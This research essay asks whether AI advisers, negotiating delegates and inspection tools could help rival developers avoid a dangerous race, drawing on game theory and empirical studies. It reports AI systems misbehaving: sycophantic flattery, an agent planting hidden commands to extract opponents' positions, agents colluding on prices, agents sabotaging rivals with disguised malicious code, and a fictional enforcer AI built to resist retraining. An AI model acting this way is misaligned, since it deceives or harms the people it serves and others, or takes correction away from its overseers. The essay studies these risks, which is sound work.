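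These models acted as leaders, not as the intent-aligned advisers that Shulman's argument requires. No principal was there to ask what a move might lead to or to say that survival mattered more than territory. The models may simply have done what the experimenter asked, which was to play a leader under pressure. The games therefore don't show that an aligned adviser would recommend escalation, but they give some support to the commenter's worry that a system can reason fluently about a crisis and still misjudge it. A leader impressed by the forecasting results could easily miss this. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one forecasting firm, Mantic, has already worked for the British government.

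### Flattery

A competent adviser might also tell users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advice-givers did. They also gave the models 2,000 online forum posts where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

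They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a written conflict and read either a flattering or a more candid AI reply. In the second, they discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat. People who got the flattering version were 28% less willing to repair the conflict in the first experiment and 10% less willing in the second, and they were more convinced they had been right. The flattering model also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Participants still rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

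In a race, a small distortion would be enough to change the leader's decision. If *q* is 20% and an adviser understates it by a third to please the leader, the leader hears about 13% and goes fast. The adviser could have a similar effect without saying anything false, for instance by dwelling on the rival's provocations and leaving out how the leader's own moves look to the rival.

Whether a flattering assistant is intent-aligned depends on what its user wants, and Christiano left that part of his definition vague. Flattery gives users what they want if they are seeking approval, but it doesn't help someone who wants to keep a friend. In the live experiment, the model flattered participants because the researchers had built it to, which was not necessarily what the participants wanted. Shulman's assumption rules out blatant lies about extermination, but it still allows plenty of flattery.

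The same experiments also give the optimists some support, since people who talked to the candid model were more willing to make peace than those who talked to the flattering one. But Cheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of model only with each other, so the difference could come from candour raising that willingness, flattery lowering it, or both. They also measured what people intended to do about private quarrels, which is quite different from what a government would do about a rival.

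### Persuasion

An adviser with bad news has to convince someone who may not want to believe it, and AI systems appear to be good at this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. On questions of British policy, AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In a test with real money, the AI's effect on donations to Save the Children was more than three times that of professional canvassers.

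The AI systems persuaded people with replies of 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were inaccurate. So an adviser that was sincerely wrong about hair-trigger threats could probably make its case about as well as one that was right. The commenter's version of the Flash War requires an adviser to persuade people of such a mistake.

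The AI's influence on participants' opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later. A leader who consulted an adviser every day would hear the warning again, but might also hear from systems working for lobbyists or rival governments.

The models in these experiments were aligned with the researchers, who had told them to persuade, not with the people they were talking to. The experiments did not test an AI advising its own principal, as a leader's adviser would. Unlike the paid volunteers in the study, most leaders also have staff who can check what an adviser tells them. Even so, checking 37 claims would take the staff far longer than the 14 minutes a typical conversation lasted.

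## Could AI negotiators reach agreements that people cannot?

Good advice cannot end a race in which each side actually does better by going fast, so the rivals need a deal. Governments and companies already know how to negotiate, so AI negotiators would matter only if they removed an obstacle that now keeps people from agreeing. One obstacle is the labour of bargaining, which can use up the available time before anyone finds acceptable terms. Another is that negotiators hide what they know, and a more skilful negotiator may not help with that.

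### The labour of bargaining

Economists use the term *transaction costs* for the effort of finding the other parties, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Ronald Coase argued that if these costs were low enough, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal that left both better off, without regulation. In practice the costs are often high. Ten parties form 45 pairs, and ten open questions with three possible answers each allow 59,049 packages, more than any team of diplomats can go through.

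Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, expects AI agents to remove most of this labour. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel trucks to enter their street. A delivery truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, then either pays or reroutes the truck. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a joint price for a factory's extra emissions. He suggests that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, also predicts a dramatic fall in transaction costs, as does Obadia (2026) in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA. These are all forecasts, and Krier offers no measurements to support his.

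Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a possible tool called *fast facilitation*. An AI system would privately interview 3 to 300 people and map where they agree and disagree. It would then propose a statement or a next step, which people would approve or complain about, and revise it until it had broad support. Forethought considers this fairly feasible. It cites the Habermas Machine, a 2024 AI mediator that drafted statements for groups to agree on, as an early version that was useful to participants. Language models have improved considerably since then, and facilitation services such as Chord already exist. But the Habermas Machine's participants were discussing their opinions and had little to give up by agreeing.

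*Automated negotiation* is closer to what rivals in a race would need. Each party has its own AI delegate, which reads the background documents, asks its principal about unclear preferences and chooses a strategy. The delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator, a separate system that can receive confidential information from both sides without passing it on. The mediator looks for terms that everyone would like, and each delegate takes them back to its principal and explains the downsides of asking for more.

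Searching through possible agreements is most useful when the parties have different priorities. Suppose two developers are negotiating over a cap on computing power and a delay before each release. The first developer values getting its way at 8 on the cap and 2 on the delay, while the second values it at 2 on the cap and 8 on the delay. Splitting the difference on both questions gives each developer 5, but if each gets its way on the question it cares about more, both get 8. People find this trade easily when there are two questions, but they can miss trades like it when there are fifty.

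AI negotiators may help less with an AI race than with Krier's trucks and factories. The race game has only two players and one question, so bargaining takes almost no effort and the obstacle is commitment. Shulman's slowdown likewise needed only a handful of governments. A real agreement would raise many more questions, such as which training runs count as fast and how long a pause should last, and the answers would need revision as the technology changed. AI negotiators would help settle and revise those terms once the parties wanted an agreement.

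Krier accepts much of this limit. His bargains depend on a state that enforces contracts. He says that no market can price a discovery that lets one actor threaten civilization, and he leaves such dangers to the state. He also notes that a government can break its own promises because nobody stands above it to enforce them. Rival governments in a race have the same problem with the promises they make to each other.

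Forethought warns that tools for easier coordination could also help AI companies collude against everyone else, or help a small group plan a coup. It still considers some kinds of coordination technology necessary for a safe transition to advanced AI, and recommends choosing the designs carefully.

### What agents have bargained for

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes a tournament in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents used the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. The first version of the paper covers 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan.

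Agents instructed to be warm and understanding reached more deals but claimed less from the deals they made. Dominant agents claimed more from their deals but created less value for the two sides together. The entry with the best combined score prepared at length before making an offer, working out its priorities, when it would walk away and what the other side might want. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for its own share.

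So an agent can serve its own side well and still make the other side better off. But no pairs of people negotiated the same cases in the tournament, so we can't tell whether the agents found deals that people would have missed. Nobody had to bear the consequences of the deals, either.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met and swapped the goods. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one its employee already had. Participants rated the deals as fair on the whole, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

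This is direct evidence that agents can bargain for people, at least over used goods among colleagues. The employer ran the market and funded the budgets, so nobody had to worry much about broken promises.

The company also ran three parallel markets for comparison. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was only $12. Participants did not notice the difference, and they rated deals by the two models almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) also reports that agents differ widely in negotiating skill.

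A government that knew of such results might refuse to negotiate through a delegate it suspected was weaker than its rival's. Refusing would leave it worse off if the alternative were a race. In the race game, two careful developers share 10, so a developer that bargained badly and got only 2 would still do better than the 1 it gets when both go fast. Leaders who worry about relative power may still reject such a bargain, since it leaves the rival with 8.

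### Deals that private information prevents

Some good deals fail however well the parties negotiate. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for one of the simplest bargains, in which a seller owns something a buyer may want. The seller loses *c* by giving it up, and the buyer gains *v* by getting it. Suppose each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own.

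The two should trade whenever *v* is larger than *c*, which happens half the time. When it does, the difference averages 1/3. Perfect bargaining would therefore yield an average gain of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

But each side has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose both write down an offer in secret, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, the buyer offers ⅔*v* + 1/12 and the seller asks for ⅔*c* + 1/4. If *v* is 0.60 and *c* is 0.45, any price in between would help both, but the buyer offers 0.48 and the seller asks for 0.55, so they don't trade.

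With these strategies, the two trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. The difference *d* = *v* − *c* has probability density 1 − *d* for positive values, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1. This equals 9/64, or about 84% of the available 1/6. The two sides trade in 28% of cases when they should trade in 50%, so nearly half of the worthwhile deals fail. The total loss is only 16% because the failed deals are the ones with the least to gain.

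Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case if both sides take part voluntarily, their numbers stay private and nobody outside adds money. The result holds for any amount of discussion and any mediator, however intelligent. To complete every good deal, a mediator would need both sides to reveal their true numbers. It would have to pay a seller with a low cost as much as that seller could make by claiming a higher cost, and the buyer would need a similar reward. Together these rewards exceed the gains from trade. In this example, an outsider would have to add 1/6 on average, which equals the average gain from completing every good deal.

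Forethought acknowledges that, given impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes benefit from misleading even a neutral mediator. It hopes for designs in which misleading the mediator rarely helps, or in which a party can't easily tell when it would.

Krier is more confident about one version of the problem, in which a developer needs homeowners' consent to build in their neighbourhood and any of them could hold out for an absurd price. He proposes that each homeowner privately enter the least they would accept, and that software turn these numbers into a single offer. Every homeowner would get the same price if the deal went ahead, so he argues that none would raise their own payment by inflating their number.

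That is true only if no one person can change the price by misreporting what they would accept. Suppose two homeowners would accept no less than 2 and 6. If both must agree and both get the same payment, the price has to be 6. If the second homeowner claims to need 7, both get 7, provided the developer is willing to spend 14. With thousands of sellers and no need for unanimity, one person's exaggeration would hardly matter. An agreement among a few AI powers is closer to the two-homeowner case, because each power can block it.

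The theorem matters less in a race if the parties are sure that a deal could benefit them both. If both knew that *v* was between 1 and 2 and *c* was between 0 and 1, they could always trade at a price of 1. The parties to a pact against a catastrophe that everyone fears may also be sure of a shared benefit, as they are in the race game.

The difficulty returns when one side says it has much less to gain from an agreement, perhaps because it is far ahead or confident that its own system is safe. The claim could be true, but a developer would have reason to make it even if it were false, to get a larger share of the gains. A way to prove such facts would remove the theorem's key assumption, which making the delegates more eloquent would not do.

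### Would a loyal delegate bluff?

Intent alignment doesn't make a delegate honest with the other side, because its principal may want it to bluff. For example, a seller with a cost of 0.45 may want its delegate to bluff by asking for 0.55. The seller could order complete honesty instead, but a seller whose delegate admitted to 0.45 would probably be offered very little more, so each side would prefer that only the other's delegate be honest.

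Delegation may also make people more willing to deceive. In *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues had people instruct machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating. People asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal or choose training data, without having to tell the machine to cheat. This happened whether delegation was optional or required. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the lead institute's account of the version published in *Nature*, adds that machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

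The tasks did not involve bargaining with a rival, so applying the findings to diplomacy is an inference. It is a fairly natural one, because "get us the best terms you can" is the kind of general goal that an AI can pursue through deception without being told to deceive. Rivals would presumably expect this and discount what each other's delegates said.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, one agent got around private information more crudely, by hiding commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their positions. It then pressed for better terms. It claimed more value than any other entry but ranked in the bottom 4% for opponents' satisfaction. The agent with the best combined score had protections against this trick. Governments are unlikely to tell an AI delegate the worst terms they would accept if the other side might extract them. Forethought says that the security needed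 for high-stakes negotiation does not yet exist.

### Making a breakdown less harmful

Principals can also limit the damage from failed talks without making their delegates more honest. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied people who hand a strategic decision to delegates without knowing how the delegates will play it. The principals may be able to agree on new instructions that achieve what Oesterheld and Conitzer call a *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the delegates would have played the original game, so the principals don't need to estimate the odds.

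Suppose two governments send AI delegates to divide some computing capacity, and each delegate can yield or stand firm. If both stand firm, the talks collapse and each side sabotages the other's data centres.

| | Second yields | Second stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **First yields** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **First stands firm** | 7, 3 | −20, −20 |

The governments now agree that if both delegates stand firm, nobody sabotages anything and the capacity stays idle, which is worth 0 to each government. They also instruct the delegates to treat that outcome as if it were still worth −20. Since the delegates weigh the same numbers as before, they should make the same choices. Three of the four outcomes are unchanged, and the fourth improves from −20 to 0 for both governments.

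The agreement can backfire without the instruction to treat 0 as −20. Suppose each delegate stands firm just often enough that the other does equally well with either choice. When a breakdown counts as −20, each stands firm 8% of the time, and each government's expected payoff is 4.84. If the governments replace the sabotage and let the delegates count a breakdown at its true value of 0, the delegates stand firm 40% of the time and the expected payoff falls to 4.20. With the instruction, they still stand firm 8% of the time, and the expected payoff rises from 4.84 to about 4.97.

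Each government has to be able to see the instructions given to the other's delegate and confirm that the delegate follows them. Otherwise, either government could secretly tell its delegate to score a breakdown as 0, and so stand firm more often against a rival whose delegate still scores it as −20. Each government also needs to know that the other has given up the sabotage. Human envoys can't offer this assurance about their instructions, because nobody can inspect an envoy's mind for a second set of orders. Software might be open to such an inspection, so AI delegates could perhaps make this deal when people could not.

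In the race game, instructing both delegates to be careful would be a safe improvement on a race, but each principal would still gain by secretly telling its own delegate to go fast.

### When every agent has its own instructions

Großmann quotes Anthropic to support his claim that alignment does not carry over to groups: "Coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level." His reference list dates the quotation to January 2026, but it appears in the conclusion of Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on 13 August 2026. Anthropic's claim is based on several experiments with Claude models.

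One case closely resembles overfishing. Agents had to submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second and flooded the system. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is.

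In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same basic structure as the race game, agents all defected at the same moment even though they could talk to each other. Anthropic attributes this to the tendency of copies of one model to make the same choice in similar situations, but that tendency could just as well have led them all to cooperate.

In one pricing game, between three and eight AI agents sold the same product, each with instructions to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board. The agents' principals gained and customers paid more. The game shows that rival agents can sustain restraint when they meet repeatedly and can all see a price cut immediately, but a secret training run is much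 harder to see.

In the most elaborate experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Over four hours, the agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly killed the others' processes, and disguised malicious code as a rival's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

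In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a contest over whose version of the software performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. That ended a pointless fight, but a principal might reasonably object to a delegate that agrees to abandon its instructions. In other runs, agents apologized, cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to decide, which left the choice with the principals. A government's delegate would also have to refer the decision to its government, which could still refuse.

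These experiments support the sentence's claim about intelligence better than its claim about alignment. Anthropic describes much of the behaviour in the software conflict as misaligned, and few users would want an agent to attack a colleague's work with malware, so the experiments don't show what three properly aligned agents would do with incompatible orders. The near-universal truces with Mythos 5 suggest that at least some of the failures may fade in later models, although Anthropic found no steady link between a model's general ability and its willingness to cooperate.

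Agents can fail to share information even when none of them gains by hiding it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as whom to hire, and divided the facts so that those known to all four pointed to the wrong answer, while the right answer depended on facts that only one agent had. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't explain these failures, since no agent had a reason to lie. The agents kept quiet or gave in to the apparent consensus, so better models or a better procedure could close this gap.

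Negotiators need to be more suspicious when others might bluff, and the newer models improved at that too. In another test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. As that rate rose, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The agent could catch the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped. But when a government shares a private estimate of its own lead, its rival may have no other information to compare it with.

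Anthropic's earlier study of agent organisations offers a possible reason why groups neglect what they have in common. In the software tasks, teams divided the work into separate problems and no agent kept track of the overall ethical goal. Delegates in a race would divide the work similarly, each looking after its own principal. Forethought's neutral mediator would make one system responsible for everyone's interests, but the rivals would first have to agree on who builds it and how each can check that it is neutral.

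## Could AI make agreements checkable and hard to break?

An agreement between rivals does little good if either can break it unnoticed. Suppose both developers in the race game promise to be careful. At *q* = 10%, each gets 5 if both keep the promise, but one that secretly goes fast gets 6, a gain of 1. If the other developer finds out, it also goes fast in the next round, and the cheat gets 1 instead of 5, a loss of 4.

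A developer gains 1 by cheating and loses 4 in the next round if caught. If it cares about both rounds equally, a detection chance above 25% deters it. A leader who expects to leave office soon might give the next round only half as much weight, which raises the threshold to 50%.

False alarms weaken the deterrent, because a developer that may face punishment anyway has less reason to be honest. Deterrence depends on the gap between the chance of catching a cheat and the chance of accusing an honest developer. If inspectors wrongly accuse 10% of honest developers, they have to catch more than 35% of cheats to deter cheating.

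If *g*, the amount a lone fast developer takes from the other, rises from 3 to 8, the cheat gets 5 + 8 − 2 = 11. It gains 6 by cheating and still loses only 4 in a round of mutual racing, so one round of punishment no longer deters it, even if detection is certain. Two rounds would take away 8 and deter it if *d* were above 75%, but those rounds won't happen if the cheat's lead lets it shut the other developer out for good. Checking therefore works only if the honest developer can lose a round and still retaliate.

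Early detection helps more. If the rival learns of the secret project in time to speed up in the same round, both go fast and the cheater gets 1 instead of 11. Even with *g* at 8, a chance of early warning above 60% gives cheating a lower expected payoff than complying. AI could help by catching more violations or catching them sooner.

### An inspector that reports only a verdict

A developer could prove that it was careful by opening its records to a rival, but the rival would then learn how its systems work. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes having an AI model read the private information and reveal only what both sides have agreed to share.

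Their simplest example is two people who want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. The two agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs. The model reads both figures and can answer only "first" or "second". In a more practical example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. The model examines the company's code and database and answers YES or NO. For an AI agreement, the model might check a developer's records for any training run that exceeded a limit.

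Cryptographers can already solve the problem of the two rich people, with mathematical guarantees. But their methods need an exactly specified calculation, and it is hard to specify one that determines whether a project is a disguised violation. Running a language model inside the encryption is possible but very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a method with which a fairly small model takes about five minutes to produce each token (roughly a word).

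The verdict model is faster because the parties accept weaker guarantees. They have to trust that the model can do the task, that nobody has planted hidden behaviour in it, that it keeps no memory of what it reads, and that the surrounding system releases only the verdict. Shumailov and colleagues call these guarantees heuristic and expect they will never be fully provable, because human language is too imprecise.

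Rivals would probably argue most about the model itself, because each would suspect a model that the other had trained. They could use one from each side, but they would need a rule for when the two disagreed. A biased model could produce false accusations if one model's report were enough, and a cheat could rely on its own model to clear it if both had to agree. An open model that both sides can study avoids some of this suspicion, but a cheat could then practise on a private copy until it found false records that the model would accept. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

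Shumailov and colleagues also tested whether an existing model was competent enough, by asking Gemini 1.5 Flash whether colourings of about a thousand random graphs were valid, meaning that no two connected points shared a colour. It recognized only 14% of the valid ones. An inspector with that record would accuse 86% of honest developers. Even if it also accused every cheat, the gap between the two rates would be 14 points, short of the 25 needed in the race game. The model is now old, and a short program can check a colouring perfectly. The researchers found that models were better at writing such a program than at judging the colouring, which suggests that an inspector should use ordinary software to check exact rules.

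Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working version of the idea. They ran small open models on Intel and Nvidia hardware that shields a computation from the machine's owner. The hardware also signs a record of which model ran, what input it received and what it output. A second model checks each output for secrets and rewrites it if necessary.

The shielding did not stop the models from revealing secrets in their answers. Prompts designed to extract protected details succeeded against the undefended models in 49% to 100% of cases. After extra training and with the second model in place, the rate was at most 4%. But a rival would ask more than once, and if each hostile question has an independent 4% chance of success, 25 questions have a 64% chance of extracting something. The figure for indirect leaks, such as paraphrases, may also be too low, because Duddu and He used the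 same kind of model to filter out these leaks and to count them.

A strict YES or NO reveals much less than a written answer, but twenty YES or NO answers can distinguish among more than a million possibilities. The parties would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the hardware manufacturer, but a Chinese developer might reasonably hesitate to trust American chips with its secrets. They also close only one of the leaks that let attackers infer secrets from signs such as timing, and don't address the others. Another problem is that the signed record shows only what the model read, so a developer could submit clean records and leave out the forbidden project.

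### Finding a project that nobody declared

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been through formal peer review, take up the problem of missing records. They consider rules on projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months. Each developer would declare its chips and what it did with them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

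- The developer really did the work it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A sensible cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three kinds but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheat will build one. The effective detection rate is then 20%, which is too low for the race game.

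Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

| Layer | How it could expose a secret project | What the parties have to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips produce signed records of their work | Chip designers, manufacturers and the security of the features |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | The traffic does not match the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted, and access to unencrypted traffic |
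| Power meters and other sensors | The chips use more power than the declared work needs | The sensors and a secure set of computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the project | Safe contact between employees and inspectors |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts contradict each other | Employees' difficulty in lying convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the project | A state's own agencies, or those of a state it trusts |

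Several weak layers can add up. If six layers each had only a 5% chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it is about 26%, which is just enough in the original race game. But the failures might not be independent, because a single hardware flaw or corrupt inspector might defeat several layers at once.

The layer built into the chips would give the clearest view of what they do, but it would also require the most trust. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for shielded computing and related hardware security. Duddu and He's prototype depends on the same family of technology. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost roughly $120 billion.

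A jointly guarded computer cluster would require less trust in the other side's chips. The inspecting side would supply the machines and guard them against tampering, while the inspected side would control the building and everything that left it. Neither would have to believe the other's promises about the hardware, but each would have to guard its part well. A verdict model could also run there, but both sides would still have to agree on the model.

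AI could also do the auditing. Fixed software can run only tests written beforehand. A human inspector can follow up a suspicious result but will remember any secrets they see. An AI auditor could choose new tests as it went and have its memory erased afterwards. Baker and colleagues thought this might become feasible, but they were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough, and noted that running them securely would be difficult.

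The same progress could remove human witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and any of them might have reported a violation. A largely automated project would need fewer people, and its leaders could choose them for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing engineering work could be required to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this behaviour, but it would need people to do so, and they could reveal what they had done.

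None of this was ready when Baker and colleagues wrote. They expected that determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress. They thought the measures involving staff could start sooner, but it was uncertain how reliable these would be. Violations also become easier to hide as better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with fewer chips. Catching a violation doesn't ensure that it is punished, and Baker and colleagues leave most of the enforcement to governments.

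### Promises written into software

When *g* is 8, the developers need something stronger than the threat of a future race, such as a binding promise about what the winner will do with its lead. If the winner had to return more than 6 of the 8 it took, the remaining gain would be below 2 and going fast would no longer be worthwhile. Such a promise could also remove a motive for war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that states have a reason to attack a rival before it develops AGI, especially if the rival cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI to dominate them.

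In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, a way to make promises binding. Each player submits a computer program to choose a move on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing.

The race game at *q* = 10% is a prisoner's dilemma, so without programs both developers go fast. Now suppose each submits this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, be careful. Otherwise, go fast.*

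The two programs match, so both developers are careful and get 5. If one developer submits a different program, the other's program goes fast and the first developer gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing its program. The response comes in the same round, so nobody has to detect a violation or wait for another round. This works just as well when *g* is 8, because a developer that cheats can never go fast alone.

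The rule is fragile, because an extra space in one program would make both go fast. A sturdier program could be careful 5% of the time without checking the other program. The rest of the time, it would simulate how the other program responds to it and copy that response. Two such programs are always careful with each other, and the 5% stops them from simulating each other forever. Against a developer that always goes fast, the program goes fast 95% of the time. With *g* at 3, that developer averages 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.25, less than the 5 it would get by being careful.

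Real developers are harder to turn into programs. Each side needs to know that the code it reads is the code that will run, which brings back the problem of trusting hardware. Reading the code of a large neural network also doesn't reliably reveal what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. And the program must control the data centres, because if a minister can still order the staff to go fast, the developer has only promised to follow its program.

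### Showing secrets only on agreed terms

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended program equilibrium to cases with private information. Their programs can disclose this information on condition that the other program will use it only in an agreed way. They proved that under certain conditions such programs can, without a mediator, reach deals that leave no mutual gain unused.

In the earlier bargain that failed because both sides exaggerated, the buyer valued the item at 0.60 and the seller's cost was 0.45. Suppose each side's program will reveal a verified value only if the other program does the same and is bound to a price halfway between the two values. The price is then 0.525, and each side gains 0.075. Neither side has to reveal its value first and risk the other taking advantage.

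Conditional disclosure gets around Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit because neither side can exaggerate a value that has been verified. An inspector may be able to verify how many chips a developer owns or how far a training run has got, but not how much a president values an extra month of lead, because that value may exist only in the president's head. Conditional disclosure is therefore more promising for disputes over facts than for disputes over how much each side wants a deal.

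### An agent that puts a treaty first

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose *treaty-following AI*, agents that carry out their principal's instructions but refuse any that would violate a chosen treaty. If such agents did most of a country's AI research, a secret project that broke the treaty would need new agents or human workers. The treaty then holds as long as the loss from replacing the agents is greater than the gain from cheating, which is 1 when *g* is 3 and 6 when *g* is 8. The other side would also have to check that the country was actually using these agents.

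In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an American and a Chinese AI jointly design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between their countries. Consensus-1 is meant to keep enforcing the treaty despite any later order or attempt to retrain it. The scenario illustrates what a solution might look like, but it isn't evidence that anyone could build one. Even in the story, only the American AI is aligned, so the Chinese government would be trusting a treaty that its own AI had not negotiated faithfully.

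Both designs differ from the intent-aligned AI that the optimistic claim began with. Suppose a government signs the treaty and later orders its AI to start a secret project. An intent-aligned system would presumably help, perhaps after a warning, whereas a treaty-following agent would refuse. That agent can still be corrigible if the government can shut it down or retrain it, but then the government can remove the refusal. Consensus-1 makes the commitment harder to undo because it also resists retraining. As a result, it is not intent-aligned with either government alone, and neither government can correct it alone.

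Optimists can reply that principals often want to be bound. A smoker may ask a friend to refuse them a cigarette later, however much they beg. In the race game, each developer would give up the ability to cheat if the other did the same. An assistant that helps its principal make such a commitment is doing what the principal wants at the time.

That answers the objection as of the day of signing, but Christiano's definition does not settle which wishes count when a principal later changes its mind. Sometimes the later wishes should take priority, for example if the enforcer has misread the treaty or new research shows that the danger was much smaller than both sides thought. A system designed to resist retraining makes such mistakes hard to correct.

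A jointly controlled enforcer would be easier to correct, because the two governments could change it together, though neither could do so alone. Its principal would be the pair of governments, and it could be intent-aligned and corrigible with respect to the pair. This works well for errors that hurt both governments, but if an error helps one of them, that government can refuse to approve the repair.

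Another design would only stop the principal from breaking the agreement in secret. The agent would obey an order to go fast, but it would inform the rival developer first. The rival would then go fast too, so the developer that broke the agreement would get 1 instead of 5. Giving the order would be pointless even with *g* at 8, provided that the rival had time to respond. The principal could still redirect the agent or shut it down, but any attempt to remove the warning would also have to trigger it. This design requires much less disobedience than Consensus-1. It fails if the developer that breaks the agreement is already so far ahead that the warning would not help the rival.

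### Commitments that serve threats

A machine that can keep a promise can also carry out a threat. *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (2024) gives a small game-theory example that doesn't involve AI. One player has information that another needs in each of two rounds. Their interests coincide in the second round, so the informed player would hurt itself by staying silent then, and it can't credibly threaten to do so. If it can commit to a plan before the game starts, the threat becomes believable, and the other player gives it what it wants in the first round.

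The same thing can happen in the race game. Suppose the first developer publishes a program that nobody can change. The program commits the first developer to being careful if the second is careful and gives it 3, and to going fast otherwise. The second developer gets 2 by agreeing and at most 1 by refusing, so it agrees, and the first ends up with 8. This avoids a race, but the first developer has used the risk of a shared catastrophe to take more than half of the second's share.

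If both developers publish this program, each demands 3 and neither pays. Both go fast, get 1 each and face a 20% chance of catastrophe, even though both programs follow their principals' instructions exactly. Without binding programs, the developers could have backed down and talked again. The power to commit also makes it urgent to commit first, which creates a kind of race.

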